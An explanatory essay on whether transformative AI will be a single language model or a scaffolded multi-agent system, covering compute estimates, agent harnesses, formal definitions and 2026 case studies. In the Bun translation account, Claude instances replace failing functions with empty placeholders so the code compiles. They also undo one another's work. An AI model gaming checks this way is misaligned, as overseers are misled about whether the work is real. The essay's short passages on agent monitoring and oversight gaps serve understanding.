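# Will the first transformative AI be a language model alone or a larger system built around one?

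## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most writing about it concerns when it will arrive, but a separate question is what form it will take. The first such AI could be a language model alone, meaning a single neural network that learned to predict the next piece of text. It could also be a larger system in which ordinary software connects one or more models to tools, a memory and perhaps sensors, and developers have trained the models further by rewarding successful actions.

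*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), calls the two ends of this range "monolithic" and "patchwork". Its example of a patchwork is a group of AI agents with different skills that writes a financial report. One agent hands the search for news and company filings to a second, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to find the trends, and the first combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. *Position*, by Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), argues that scaling up one model is not the only path to general AI. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, leaves both possibilities open in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects "powerful AI" to resemble today's language models in form, though it "might involve several interacting models".

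### Training a language model

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Before a language model can use text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a whole number. The network turns the tokens it has received so far into a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, developers feed existing text through the network, compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The network learns what it can of grammar and chemistry from these corrections over trillions of tokens, without anyone programming in the rules or facts.

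The total arithmetic in this process is the model's training compute. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. A rule of thumb estimates it from two quantities, the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The rule goes back to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and researchers still use it, for instance to compare the chemistry models in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026). An appendix to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains the factor of 6. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The correction then runs backward and needs two more calculations of about the same size. One finds how the error depends on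 each parameter, and the other finds how it depends on the intermediate values passed between layers. Those add 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 per parameter per token.

Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and a training text of 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13):

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

A machine performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,800 years for this. Twenty thousand such machines would need about 69 days if none were ever idle. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, so the imaginary model would need hundreds of times more computation.

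The rule is rough. It leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which the network relates the tokens of a passage to one another, and that compute grows with the length of the passage. Some networks also use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those *N* is the number of active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters on each token, its training compute would drop to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would take up the same amount of storage. The rule also covers only one training run of one network, so the compute for a second model or a failed run has to be counted separately.

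### Learning from checkable results

After pretraining, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest kind of RL, a program does the scoring, for example by checking the model's solution to a mathematics problem against a known answer or by running tests on code the model has written.

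The idea is older than its use on language models. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, illustrates it with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its first moves were random. After each game, training strengthened the network's association between the board positions and the winning side, and over a very large number of games the program became very good. Chess has an unambiguous result, and code often does too. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra pointed out that programming is unusually rich in feedback, because anyone can see whether the code worked and passed its tests. Research as a whole is much harder to score. Karnofsky imagines an AI that plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement" while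 a panel of human judges rates its moves, but he calls the scheme wildly impractical.

RL also uses compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), a study of RL on mathematics, applies the same 6 FLOP per parameter to every token in a training step. Generating the attempts takes roughly 2 more FLOP per parameter for each token, so we need to specify whether a compute total includes them. RL changes the network's parameter values but leaves it the same network, so the trained model is still a language model in the sense used here.

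### Running the model, and the loop around it

Running a finished model is called inference, and it needs only the forward pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) puts inference compute at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, plus the compute for attention. For the trillion-parameter model, this is 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. At that rate, the compute used to train the model could process 60 trillion tokens, enough for 60 million tasks of a million tokens each. Training happens once, but every task requires inference, and a user who wants a better answer can often use more inference compute for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. *AI scaling*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity.

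A language model by itself takes in and outputs tokens; it cannot open a file. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and determines when it runs. When the scaffold runs the model in a loop, so that the model acts, receives the result and acts again, the combination is an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes most agents as little more than a language model using tools in a loop.

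*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes such a loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that describes the project to newcomers. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the current folder and permissions, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model outputs a request for a command that prints the README. The harness runs that command on the user's computer, appends the printed text to the prompt, and calls the model again. The input now includes the file's contents, and the next output can be another command, such as one that edits the file. The cycle continues until the model produces an ordinary message, in this case that it has added the diagram, and the harness returns control to the user.

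The parameters stay the same throughout, so everything the model retains from one step to the next is in the prompt. The prompt grows with each pass, and managing it is a large part of the harness's job. A model can process only a limited number of tokens in one call (its context window), and Bolin notes that an agent could use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

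The growing prompt also increases the computation an agent needs. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens. If the computer reprocesses the whole prompt every time, it processes about 5 million tokens. If it stores and reuses its earlier calculations, as Codex is designed to allow, it processes 100,000. With the trillion-parameter model, this takes 10^19 FLOP without reuse and 2 × 10^17 with it. The formula 6 × *N* × *D* does not count any of this computation.

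### What counts as transformative

Forecasters define transformative AI by its effects on the world and mostly don't specify how it would be built. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects several early definitions. Karnofsky's, from 2016, requires AI to bring about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Another, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, requires AI to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work. These thresholds are deliberately high. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Karnofsky and Cotra both worked, remarks that people who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" typically mean a much smaller change.

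In the 2022 interview, Cotra measured the transformation by economic growth, which she put at roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and 1% after it, a tenfold acceleration. Growth today is 2–3%, so another tenfold step would mean 20–30% a year, and the economy would double in about three or four years instead of the 23 to 35 it takes now. Her definition concerns what the AI could do if its owners sold it wherever it was profitable, so transformative AI would still count as such if a government kept it for military use. The definition also covers "either one system or a collection of systems".

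Karnofsky describes one route to such effects, which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, again as a single system or a collection. He thinks a collection is quite likely. Different AIs might learn to write papers, criticise designs or check for errors, while "manager" AIs divide the work. Companies might build these AIs separately until some set of them could do everything that used to need a researcher.

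Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, concerns breadth of ability. Tomašev and colleagues define it as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Karnofsky coined PASTA to make the point that something narrower would be enough to transform the world. Conversely, an AGI might change little if it cost more to run than the people it replaced.

These definitions lead to different answers about form because they require different kinds of work. Research done entirely on a computer, such as writing code, proving theorems or designing a better AI, needs only text as input and output, with a harness to run the programs. Cotra came to think that software engineering alone might be enough to start the process, since it would speed up AI research. If transformative AI were ten years of research away, she reasoned, an AI that made the research ten times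 faster would reduce that to one year. Amodei's "powerful AI" also has no body. It has the interfaces of a person who works remotely, and it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, although the speed of the physical world may slow it down.

How much partial automation speeds up research depends on how much work is left over. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, names full automation as the weakest point of his argument and asks what would follow if AI could automate only 99% of what research needs. If a project's steps have to be done in sequence and 1% of the work still goes at the human pace, the whole project can go almost a hundred times as fast. If a fifth of the original time goes to experiments that nobody can hurry, it can go at most five times as fast.

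Requiring AI to do physical work across the economy sets a still higher bar. An economic model from Anthropic assumes that AI directly affects management, professional, sales and office jobs, but not the jobs of construction workers and electricians. If AI has to take over those manual jobs as well, it will presumably need robots and sensors, and a text predictor with a command line would not be enough. Tomašev and colleagues consider an intermediate case in which a collective of agents sets the goals and pays humans to do the physical tasks. They would count that as patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense. Under Cotra's definition, the test would be whether growth could reach 20–30% with humans still doing the manual work.

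### Why the form matters

Some well-known forecasts depend on the answer. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train one "transformative model", as a step towards estimating when somebody could afford it. Epoch AI's guide to the report notes that the effects need not come from a single model, though assuming one may still be a reasonable approximation. If a scaffold lets a smaller model have the same effects, the forecast overestimates the training compute needed and gives too late a date. It can also give too early a date. Three specialised models of the size in the worked example would need 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP between them, and a system that ran thousands of agents for months on every problem could be affordable to train but too expensive to use.

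The other reason is oversight. Karnofsky says that most of what is inside AlphaZero is "just a vast set of numbers", the strengths of the connections in the network. Someone who looks there to find out why it made a move will not find "control the center of the board". In a system of several parts, many of the messages between the parts are in plain language or code. Anthropic recommends that developers take advantage of this by putting automatic checks between the steps of a task and making an agent's plans visible. In the Codex example, a supervisor could read the command before the harness ran it.

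The advantage is partial, since a neural network still produces each of those readable steps. The record between steps can also have gaps. When Codex shortens a long conversation, part of what it carries forward is an encrypted item that the user cannot read. Tomašev and colleagues see a further, serious risk in larger groups of agents. A developer can test a single model's abilities before release, but general ability that emerged from many agents trading tasks might have no clear moment of arrival and no single company responsible for it. They propose watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but no member can solve alone, because testing each member separately would miss this ability.

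## Where a language model ends and a larger system begins

A language model in the strict sense could not transform anything, because it does nothing until other software runs it. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, calls the network by itself the "bare-bones" model. To produce even a sentence, a program has to repeatedly draw a token from the network's probabilities, append it to the text and run the network again. A chatbot needs an outer loop that alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Shanahan then adds images as input, tools such as a Python interpreter, and finally a robot's camera and limbs. People use "language model" to mean these larger systems as well as the network inside them.

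Confusing a language model with the larger system around it can cause mistakes. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, quotes a warning from the academic publisher SAGE that some models may have incomplete knowledge because their training data stop at a certain year. That is true of the model itself, but a product that also searches the web can find a paper from last week.

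The labels "monolithic" and "patchwork" don't settle such cases, since one network can sit inside an enormous amount of software, and several networks can work together with very little. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, ran into a similar problem when they compared ten older cognitive architectures (designs for a whole artificial mind) with several dozen modern agent systems. A "memory" could be an event log, a searchable store, the current prompt or a library of skills. So they described each mechanism by its properties instead, such as what triggers it and what persists afterwards. For the form of transformative AI, five questions cover most of what matters:

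1. How many separately trained networks does the system contain?
2. Does the model choose the next step, or does code that people wrote in advance?
3. Did developers train the weights (the network's parameters) by RL inside the loop?
4. Does anything persist or keep learning between runs?
5. What goes in and out besides text?

A system's training compute depends partly on how many different networks it uses. Extra copies of a network don't add to it, because a thousand agents running the same network need only one training run.

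The model and the software around it usually share control over the next step. In Codex, that software, called the harness, keeps the loop going, but the model's output determines each command and when the loop stops. A programmer could instead fix the whole sequence in advance, for example a draft, a check and a revision, so that the model only produces the text for each step.

If developers train a model with tools attached, using reinforcement learning, its weights adapt to that scaffold and the model may do worse without it. A scaffold added after training is easier to replace.

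Lin distinguishes three places where a system can hold information: the weights, the prompt and external storage. The weights stay fixed during use and the prompt lasts only as long as the conversation or task, so an agent that seems to have learned from yesterday's conversation may be reading a stored note about it. A company can also train on the logs later, which puts the lesson into the weights, but only those of the next version.

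Shanahan's example of what text leaves out is whether a particular pot is full of water. A simple chatbot cannot go and look. A robot with a camera could, but it would take in images and produce movements, not just text.

### A formal definition

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, give a mathematical definition of a scaffolded system. Let Σ* be the set of all finite strings of symbols. A *recursive agentic system* is a pair (𝒮, ℱ), where:

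- ℱ = (*f*₁, …, *f*ₖ) is a list of generators, each of them a function from Σ* to Σ*;
- 𝒮 = (*S*₁, …, *S*ₘ) is a list of scaffolds, each of them a deterministic program that takes in a string and, if it halts, outputs a string.

A running scaffold can make two kinds of request. GEN(*u*) sends the string *u* to one of the generators and returns its output. SELF(*u*) starts a new run of one of the scaffolds on *u* and pauses the current run until the new one returns its result.

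The generators produce text, and the scaffolds determine which text goes where and when. A generator can be a language model or any other tool that takes in a string and returns one.

One of the paper's examples is a system for proving theorems, with two scaffolds called PROVER and VERIFIER. PROVER receives a goal, gets a proof attempt from its generator and passes the attempt to VERIFIER. VERIFIER sends it to a second generator, which classifies the attempt as correct, wrong or incomplete. If the attempt is incomplete, the second generator also lists the subgoals that still need a proof, and VERIFIER starts a new run of PROVER on each. Those runs can start further runs. The original goal counts as proved only if every subgoal is proved.

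Neither *k* nor *m* is the number of networks. The list of generators includes ordinary programs as well as networks, and the number of scaffolds depends on how the system is written down, because a programmer could merge PROVER and VERIFIER into one scaffold with a switch at the start.

The definition lets Yang and colleagues prove how much a scaffold can add in principle. Suppose the model can process at most *S* tokens at a time. If it writes all its reasoning in one sequence and never deletes anything, it can solve only problems that take a computer up to roughly *S*² steps. If the scaffold periodically replaces the reasoning with a summary, the system can solve problems that take far more steps, but everything the model still needs has to fit in *S* tokens. With nested calls, the scaffold can set unfinished work aside and return to it later, so the system can solve problems whose number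 of steps grows exponentially with *S*. At this level of analysis, a more elaborate scaffold adds nothing further if *S* and the limit on nesting stay the same.

These results show what some network of the right kind could do with unlimited time. They don't show that training would produce that network, or that anyone could afford to run it.

The definition also leaves several of the five questions open. It takes the generators as given, regardless of how developers trained them, and it can include a camera image only if something first converts the image to a string. The system it describes also keeps nothing from one run to the next. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival definition, which represents an agent as a graph of models and tools, with arrows showing where each output goes. It handles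 memory by taking the stored record as part of the input and returning the updated record at the end, but something outside the graph still has to keep the record between runs.

### Is the whole system a language model too?

In Yang and colleagues' definition, the system takes in a string and, if every part halts, returns a string. It is therefore the same kind of function as its generators, so a larger system could use it as a generator.

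Alex Zhang, a researcher at MIT, argues in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026) that a scaffold can itself be a language model. Zhang writes that before the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, a language model was "merely a probabilistic function from text to text" and didn't have to be a neural network. A scaffold with a model inside fits that definition because it also takes in text and returns text with some probability. Zhang expects that the language models people use in the near future will be what they now call scaffolds.

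The point about the definition is right. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, defines language models as probability distributions over sequences of words. By that standard, a table of how often each word follows each other word would qualify. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, had already treated combinations of models, including ones with verifiers and tools, as probabilistic models in their own right. For example, suppose a model answers a question *q* by first writing some reasoning *r* and then an answer *a*. The probability of the answer is

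P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*r* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *r*)

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning. The formula gives a proper probability, but nobody can add up that many terms, so in practice people have to estimate it by running the system many times. With the bare network, anyone with access to its probabilities can calculate how likely a given text is by multiplying them token by token.

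Zhang's own example is the recursive language model, which *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes as a scaffold with the same outside interface as a language model. The scaffold stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the network only a short description of it, such as its length and first few words. The network then writes code to examine the prompt. That code can split the prompt into a thousand pieces, call a model on each piece in a loop, and store the answers in other variables. After each round, the network sees only a short extract of what the code printed. The run ends when the code puts a result in a variable named Final, which the scaffold returns to the user.

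This lets the system work on prompts of more than 10 million tokens, though GPT-5, the main model in the experiments, can take in only 272,000 at once. A user sees a prompt go in and an answer come out. Code outside the network chooses many of the steps in between, but the network wrote that code during the task, rather than a programmer writing it beforehand.

Zhang's argument covers too much. A person at a terminal who reads messages and types replies is also a probabilistic function from text to text, and so is a bank's customer-service department. We could exclude people by requiring a computer program, but that would still include a search engine, or ten thousand agents with a shared database and several different networks, as long as they had a single text box at the front. Almost any transformative AI that worked through text would then be a language model by definition.

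The broad definition excludes robots, because they are not text-to-text functions. It also excludes systems that learn from each task, at least if the function must be fixed, because their answers to the same prompt would change over time. But it puts a system with one trained network in the same category as a system with six, and anyone forecasting training compute has to distinguish between them. The narrower sense, a single trained network, is more useful for that purpose.

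Zhang's prediction about products can still be right. In June 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced Fugu, which customers use through the same kind of interface as a single model. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, it is a language model trained to call other language models from a pool that includes more instances of Fugu. A customer could reasonably call Fugu one model, although an answer may draw on several networks.

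### Hard cases

A mixture-of-experts network has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small gate that sends every token to a few of them. It is one network rather than a team of models, because developers train the gate and the experts together in one run. The experts need not match subjects that a person would recognise, such as law or chemistry.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, also involves only one network. Liu and colleagues represent a reasoning model as a graph with a single node. In the formalism of Yang and colleagues, even the loop that samples tokens one at a time is part of a scaffold. If that loop counted as a larger system, no usable language model would be "alone", so we have to draw the line above it. The plain agent loop, with a command line and no other aids, is a reasonable place.

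A model that calls copies of itself is still one network. The recursive language model built on GPT-5 uses two networks, because Zhang and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the inner calls to save money. They also trained a version of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, for this scaffold, using 1,000 selected runs by a much larger model. This raised the small model's scores by a median of 28%. The training was imitation rather than RL, so the answer to the third question is no, although the weights did adapt to the loop.

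OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request, with smaller versions of both models for users who reach their limits. Between runs, OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand. The company planned to merge these abilities into a single model, which would reduce the number of networks, though users might hardly notice the change.

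A proof checker is an ordinary program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. It has no weights, so it doesn't count as another network, but its result can determine what the system does next. Developers can also use a checker only during RL, to score attempts. Those scores help shape the weights, but the finished model runs without the checker. A description of the running system would then leave out the checker, even though it may have been essential to building the system.

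An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the language network processes along with its tokens. The system has two networks if developers train the encoder separately beforehand, and one if they train everything together from the start. The encoder is usually much smaller than the language network, so it makes little difference to the compute. In both cases, the system takes images as input as well as text.

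### Taking a part away

Another way to decide whether a system is "really" the model is to ask whether the model would still be transformative without the scaffold around it. The comparison has to hold total compute fixed, because a scaffold that calls a model a hundred times might do better only by running it more. The model alone should therefore get the freed compute for longer reasoning or more attempts. If it would still be transformative, the scaffold was not necessary.

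The result depends on which model is in the scaffold, as some invented scores show:

| | Plain loop | Rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 40 |
| Strong model | 50 | 80 |

Removing the rich scaffold lowers the weak model's score by 20 points and the strong model's by 30. Proportionally, the scaffold helps the weak model more, doubling its score while multiplying the strong model's by only 1.6. Switching from the weak model in a plain loop to the strong model in a rich scaffold raises the score by 60 points. The better model alone would add 30 and the scaffold alone 20, and the remaining 10 appear only when both are present. No measurement can assign those 10 points to one or the other. Splitting them evenly would credit the scaffold with 25 points, but removing it lowers the score by 20 or 30, depending on the model.

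The answer also depends on where the threshold for "transformative" is set. If it is 70, only the strong model in the rich scaffold passes, so both parts are necessary. If it is 45, the strong model passes in a plain loop, so the scaffold is not needed. If it is 30, either the strong model or the rich scaffold is enough to pass, but the weak model in a plain loop fails. Someone who changed only one part at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

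An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that the choice of score matters as well. They trained small networks to work out whether the player to move in a game of Go on a 4×4 board can force a win. Every network had 3.18 million parameters and learned from the same records of correct searches. One worked in the recursive scaffold, and another wrote its whole search as a single chain of thought. On new positions like those in training, the recursive version reproduced the entire search correctly 91.8% of the time and the single chain 73.4%. On the final verdict alone, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%. Removing the scaffold therefore lowered accuracy by about 18 points on the full search but only 2 on the verdict. Yang and colleagues put more weight on the search, since a network can use shortcuts to guess a verdict that has only two possible values.

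The Go comparison was fairer than deleting a scaffold, because each network had trained in the setting where it was tested. If the researchers had forced the recursive network to write one long chain, it would probably have failed for lack of practice. Any large model that developers trained by RL with tools would probably fail without those tools for the same reason. To find out whether the scaffold was necessary, developers would have to train another model without it at the same total cost, which hardly anyone could afford for the largest models.

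### What "language models will not reach AGI" can mean

People who say that language models will never reach AGI may mean different things. Some may mean that only adding more parameters and text to the current design won't be enough. Others may mean that a network trained only to predict text will fall short at any size, though the same network might succeed if developers trained it towards other goals. Still others may mean that the transformer is the obstacle, and that a model with a different internal design could succeed even if it learned from text.

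Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is one of the sceptics. The 2026 update to Byrnes (2023), *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, compares language models to chess engines, which get better every year but aren't going to take over the world. On a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, a chess engine would level off at 50%. Similarly, language models might keep improving at many things and still lack other abilities that transformative AI needs. Rising benchmark scores don't refute this unless the benchmarks test those missing abilities. Byrnes hasn't published most of the reasoning, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI, so the claim is hard for others to test.

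In the discussion under the post, Byrnes said that RL is necessary for dangerous levels of capability. He didn't count training on human ratings of a model's answers, because it was only a finishing step, while RL is much more central in the brain. His objection is mainly to the training objective. If RL became the larger part of a language model's training, this objection would be much weaker, even if the network were still a transformer.

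Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers which current AI methods sceptics of language models expect AGI to use. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but won't be a language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. The post applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the wait for the next breakthrough is about as long as the time since the last one. The transformer is nine years old, so the middle estimate for an equally large advance is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, the same method gives sixteen years, with a 25% chance within about five. One past breakthrough is very weak evidence for a waiting time, but the calculation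 shows that sceptics of language models need not expect AGI to be far away.

All these claims are about the network, so even if they are true, they may not hold for a larger system in which another part supplies what the network lacks. A chess engine can't answer sports trivia, but a program that sent chess puzzles to the engine and trivia questions to a search engine could do well on both halves of Byrnes's test.

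## What the strongest AI systems of 2026 are made of

Coding agents are the easiest AI systems to study because many developers publish the source code of their harnesses. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the code of 13 such agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The study excludes Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without publishing the source. The source code of Cursor and GitHub Copilot Workspace is also closed.

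### Thirteen coding agents

In nine of the 13 agents, the model chooses the tools and the next step. Seven of the nine mainly use the plain agent loop. Another, Moatless Tools, can put the steps of that loop inside Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in the Go program AlphaGo. The search tries alternative continuations, gives each a reward between −100 and +100, and passes that reward back to the steps that led to it, so that later attempts concentrate on the more promising branches.

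Other agents leave less to the model. Agentless is a fixed series of ten scripts that narrow down where the fault is, have the model write 20 candidate fixes independently, and pick one by majority vote. Aider gives its model no tools, so the user has to choose the files, but its harness runs the project's tests after an edit and returns any errors to the model for another try. Most agents mix such patterns, and Rombaut found only two that rely on a single one.

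The number of tools ranges from none to 37, but it is a poor guide to what an agent can do. Every agent in which the model is in charge can read, search, edit and run code. One of them, mini-swe-agent, does all four with a single tool, the command line. Its developers built it as the simplest complete harness, and it is almost exactly the "plain agent loop" that counts here as a language model alone. It cannot shorten its prompt, so it crashes when a task outgrows the context window. The other agents handle long tasks in many ways. For example, SWE-agent drops older tool results, while Gemini CLI replaces the conversation with a summary and then calls the model once more to check whether the summary lost anything important.

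Ten of the 13 systems use more than one model, mostly to save money by sending routine work to a cheaper one. Codex uses four. The main model writes the code, and a second rates the risk of tool calls from 0 to 100. The harness blocks any call rated above 80. The other two extract notes from past sessions and merge them into a memory for later sessions. The main model can also start sub-agents, give each its own prompt and part of the task, and collect their results.

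Most of these agents are already larger systems by the first of the five questions. But that is based on counting model names, and the number of names may differ from the number of pretraining runs. For example, two of the models listed in Codex's code, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.3-codex, could come from separate pretraining runs or from one run followed by different further training.

When Codex shortens a conversation in the middle of a task, its code puts the opening context back just above the user's last message. Rombaut says this placement matches the model's training, so OpenAI probably trained the model with the Codex harness or one very like it.

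Rombaut didn't measure performance, so the study shows which parts are common but not which ones an agent needs. Rombaut thinks the choice of model affects benchmark scores more than the design of the scaffold does.

### One engineer and 64 Claudes

In May 2026 a single engineer used Claude Code to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation covered about 535,000 lines of Zig and took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a first-hand account of the project, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

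Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Zig leaves to the programmer and Rust's compiler enforces. Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

The work ran in about 50 loops with the same basic division of labour. One instance of Claude wrote code, two reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers received only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught, for example, a bug that would have made the program free the same piece of memory twice. At the peak, 64 instances ran at once.

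Two ordinary programs, the compiler and Bun's existing test suite, did much of the checking. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, listed about 16,000 errors, and the loops divided these among the 64 instances. The test suite, which makes more than a million checks on some platforms, came next. It worked unchanged because it was written in TypeScript rather than Zig. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

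Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output, and when something went wrong he had Claude change the loop instead of fixing the code himself. Early on, the instances kept undoing one another's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, when the task was to make everything compile, Claude replaced functions that contained errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

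The translation passed every test on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, but it still introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a safety check also carried out a necessary update. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but Rust leaves them out of the version that users get, so the update no longer ran there.

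Sumner names only one model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which he used for "much of" the work. If it did nearly all of the work, the 64 instances needed only one training run. Sumner reports 5.9 billion new input tokens, 690 million output tokens and 72 billion input tokens reused from earlier calculations, for around $165,000 at list prices. He doesn't give the model's size, but with the imaginary trillion-parameter model from the first section, the new input and output tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, leaving out attention, or about a nine-thousandth of the compute needed to train that model.

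### Systems that prove theorems

According to Aarhus University, the strongest systems for research mathematics are typically agentic harnesses built on general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro. Some write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which experts have to check. Others use Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. Lean proofs can be very long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* documents an August 2026 run in which Claude took about eleven days to write a complete proof of the theorem, using only Lean's three standard axioms.

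On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we add the square root of −5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group of a number system measures how badly unique factorisation fails there. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted, among other things, that across the number systems built from square roots of negative numbers, the class group has an average of exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for third powers in 1971, but for fifth powers they could not even show that the average was finite.

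The proof came from Cogentic, a multi-agent system running on an internal version of Gemini 4. The most detailed description is in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). In each round, a scheduler splits the problem into several lines of attack, and separate provers pursue them in parallel. One group of reviewers looks for errors in each draft, while another compares all the round's drafts to find shared mistakes. The reviewers treat every step as wrong and every citation as false unless there is a strict proof.

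When a draft fails, the system keeps any intermediate result that passes a second check. It records these results and the dead ends in a permanent ledger, so that later rounds can build on the results and avoid the dead ends. The rules forbid the scheduler from guessing the answer or favouring one approach. Once the prose proof is finished, another part of Cogentic translates the main theorems into Lean.

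Cogentic first proved that the average grows at most like a power of a logarithm, and then that it stays below a fixed number. The research team pushed for the exact value, and the system proved that the average is more than 1 and finally that it is 2. The one outside collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano, worked out the central idea by studying the finished proof. He generalized it from 5 to every odd prime and gave the resulting method back to the agents, which used it to prove the results in a second paper. Pagano also used Aletheia 2, a separate agent system on the same model, which helped make sense of Cogentic's long output and found a new bound for seventh powers.

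Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) says that Cogentic made the discovery under Pagano's guidance. Pagano already had experience with such systems, having co-written Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, the paper on the first Aletheia. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes another Cogentic paper, which presents an algorithm for splitting whole numbers into primes. If the proof is correct, the algorithm improves on a guaranteed running time that two mathematicians established in 1992. According to Google, Cogentic produced both the proof and its Lean formalization with no human input after the initial prompt. Google had not yet published the Lean files when Exame's report appeared in November.

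DeepMind has not released the version of Gemini 4 behind these results, and by 3 December it had not published the Lean files for the Cohen–Lenstra papers. Neither 凤凰网 nor Radar Digital reports the number of agents, the compute used or the cost, so we can't tell whether Cogentic is similar in scale to the Bun project or a hundred times larger. We also don't know whether the provers and reviewers all run the same network or differently trained versions of it.

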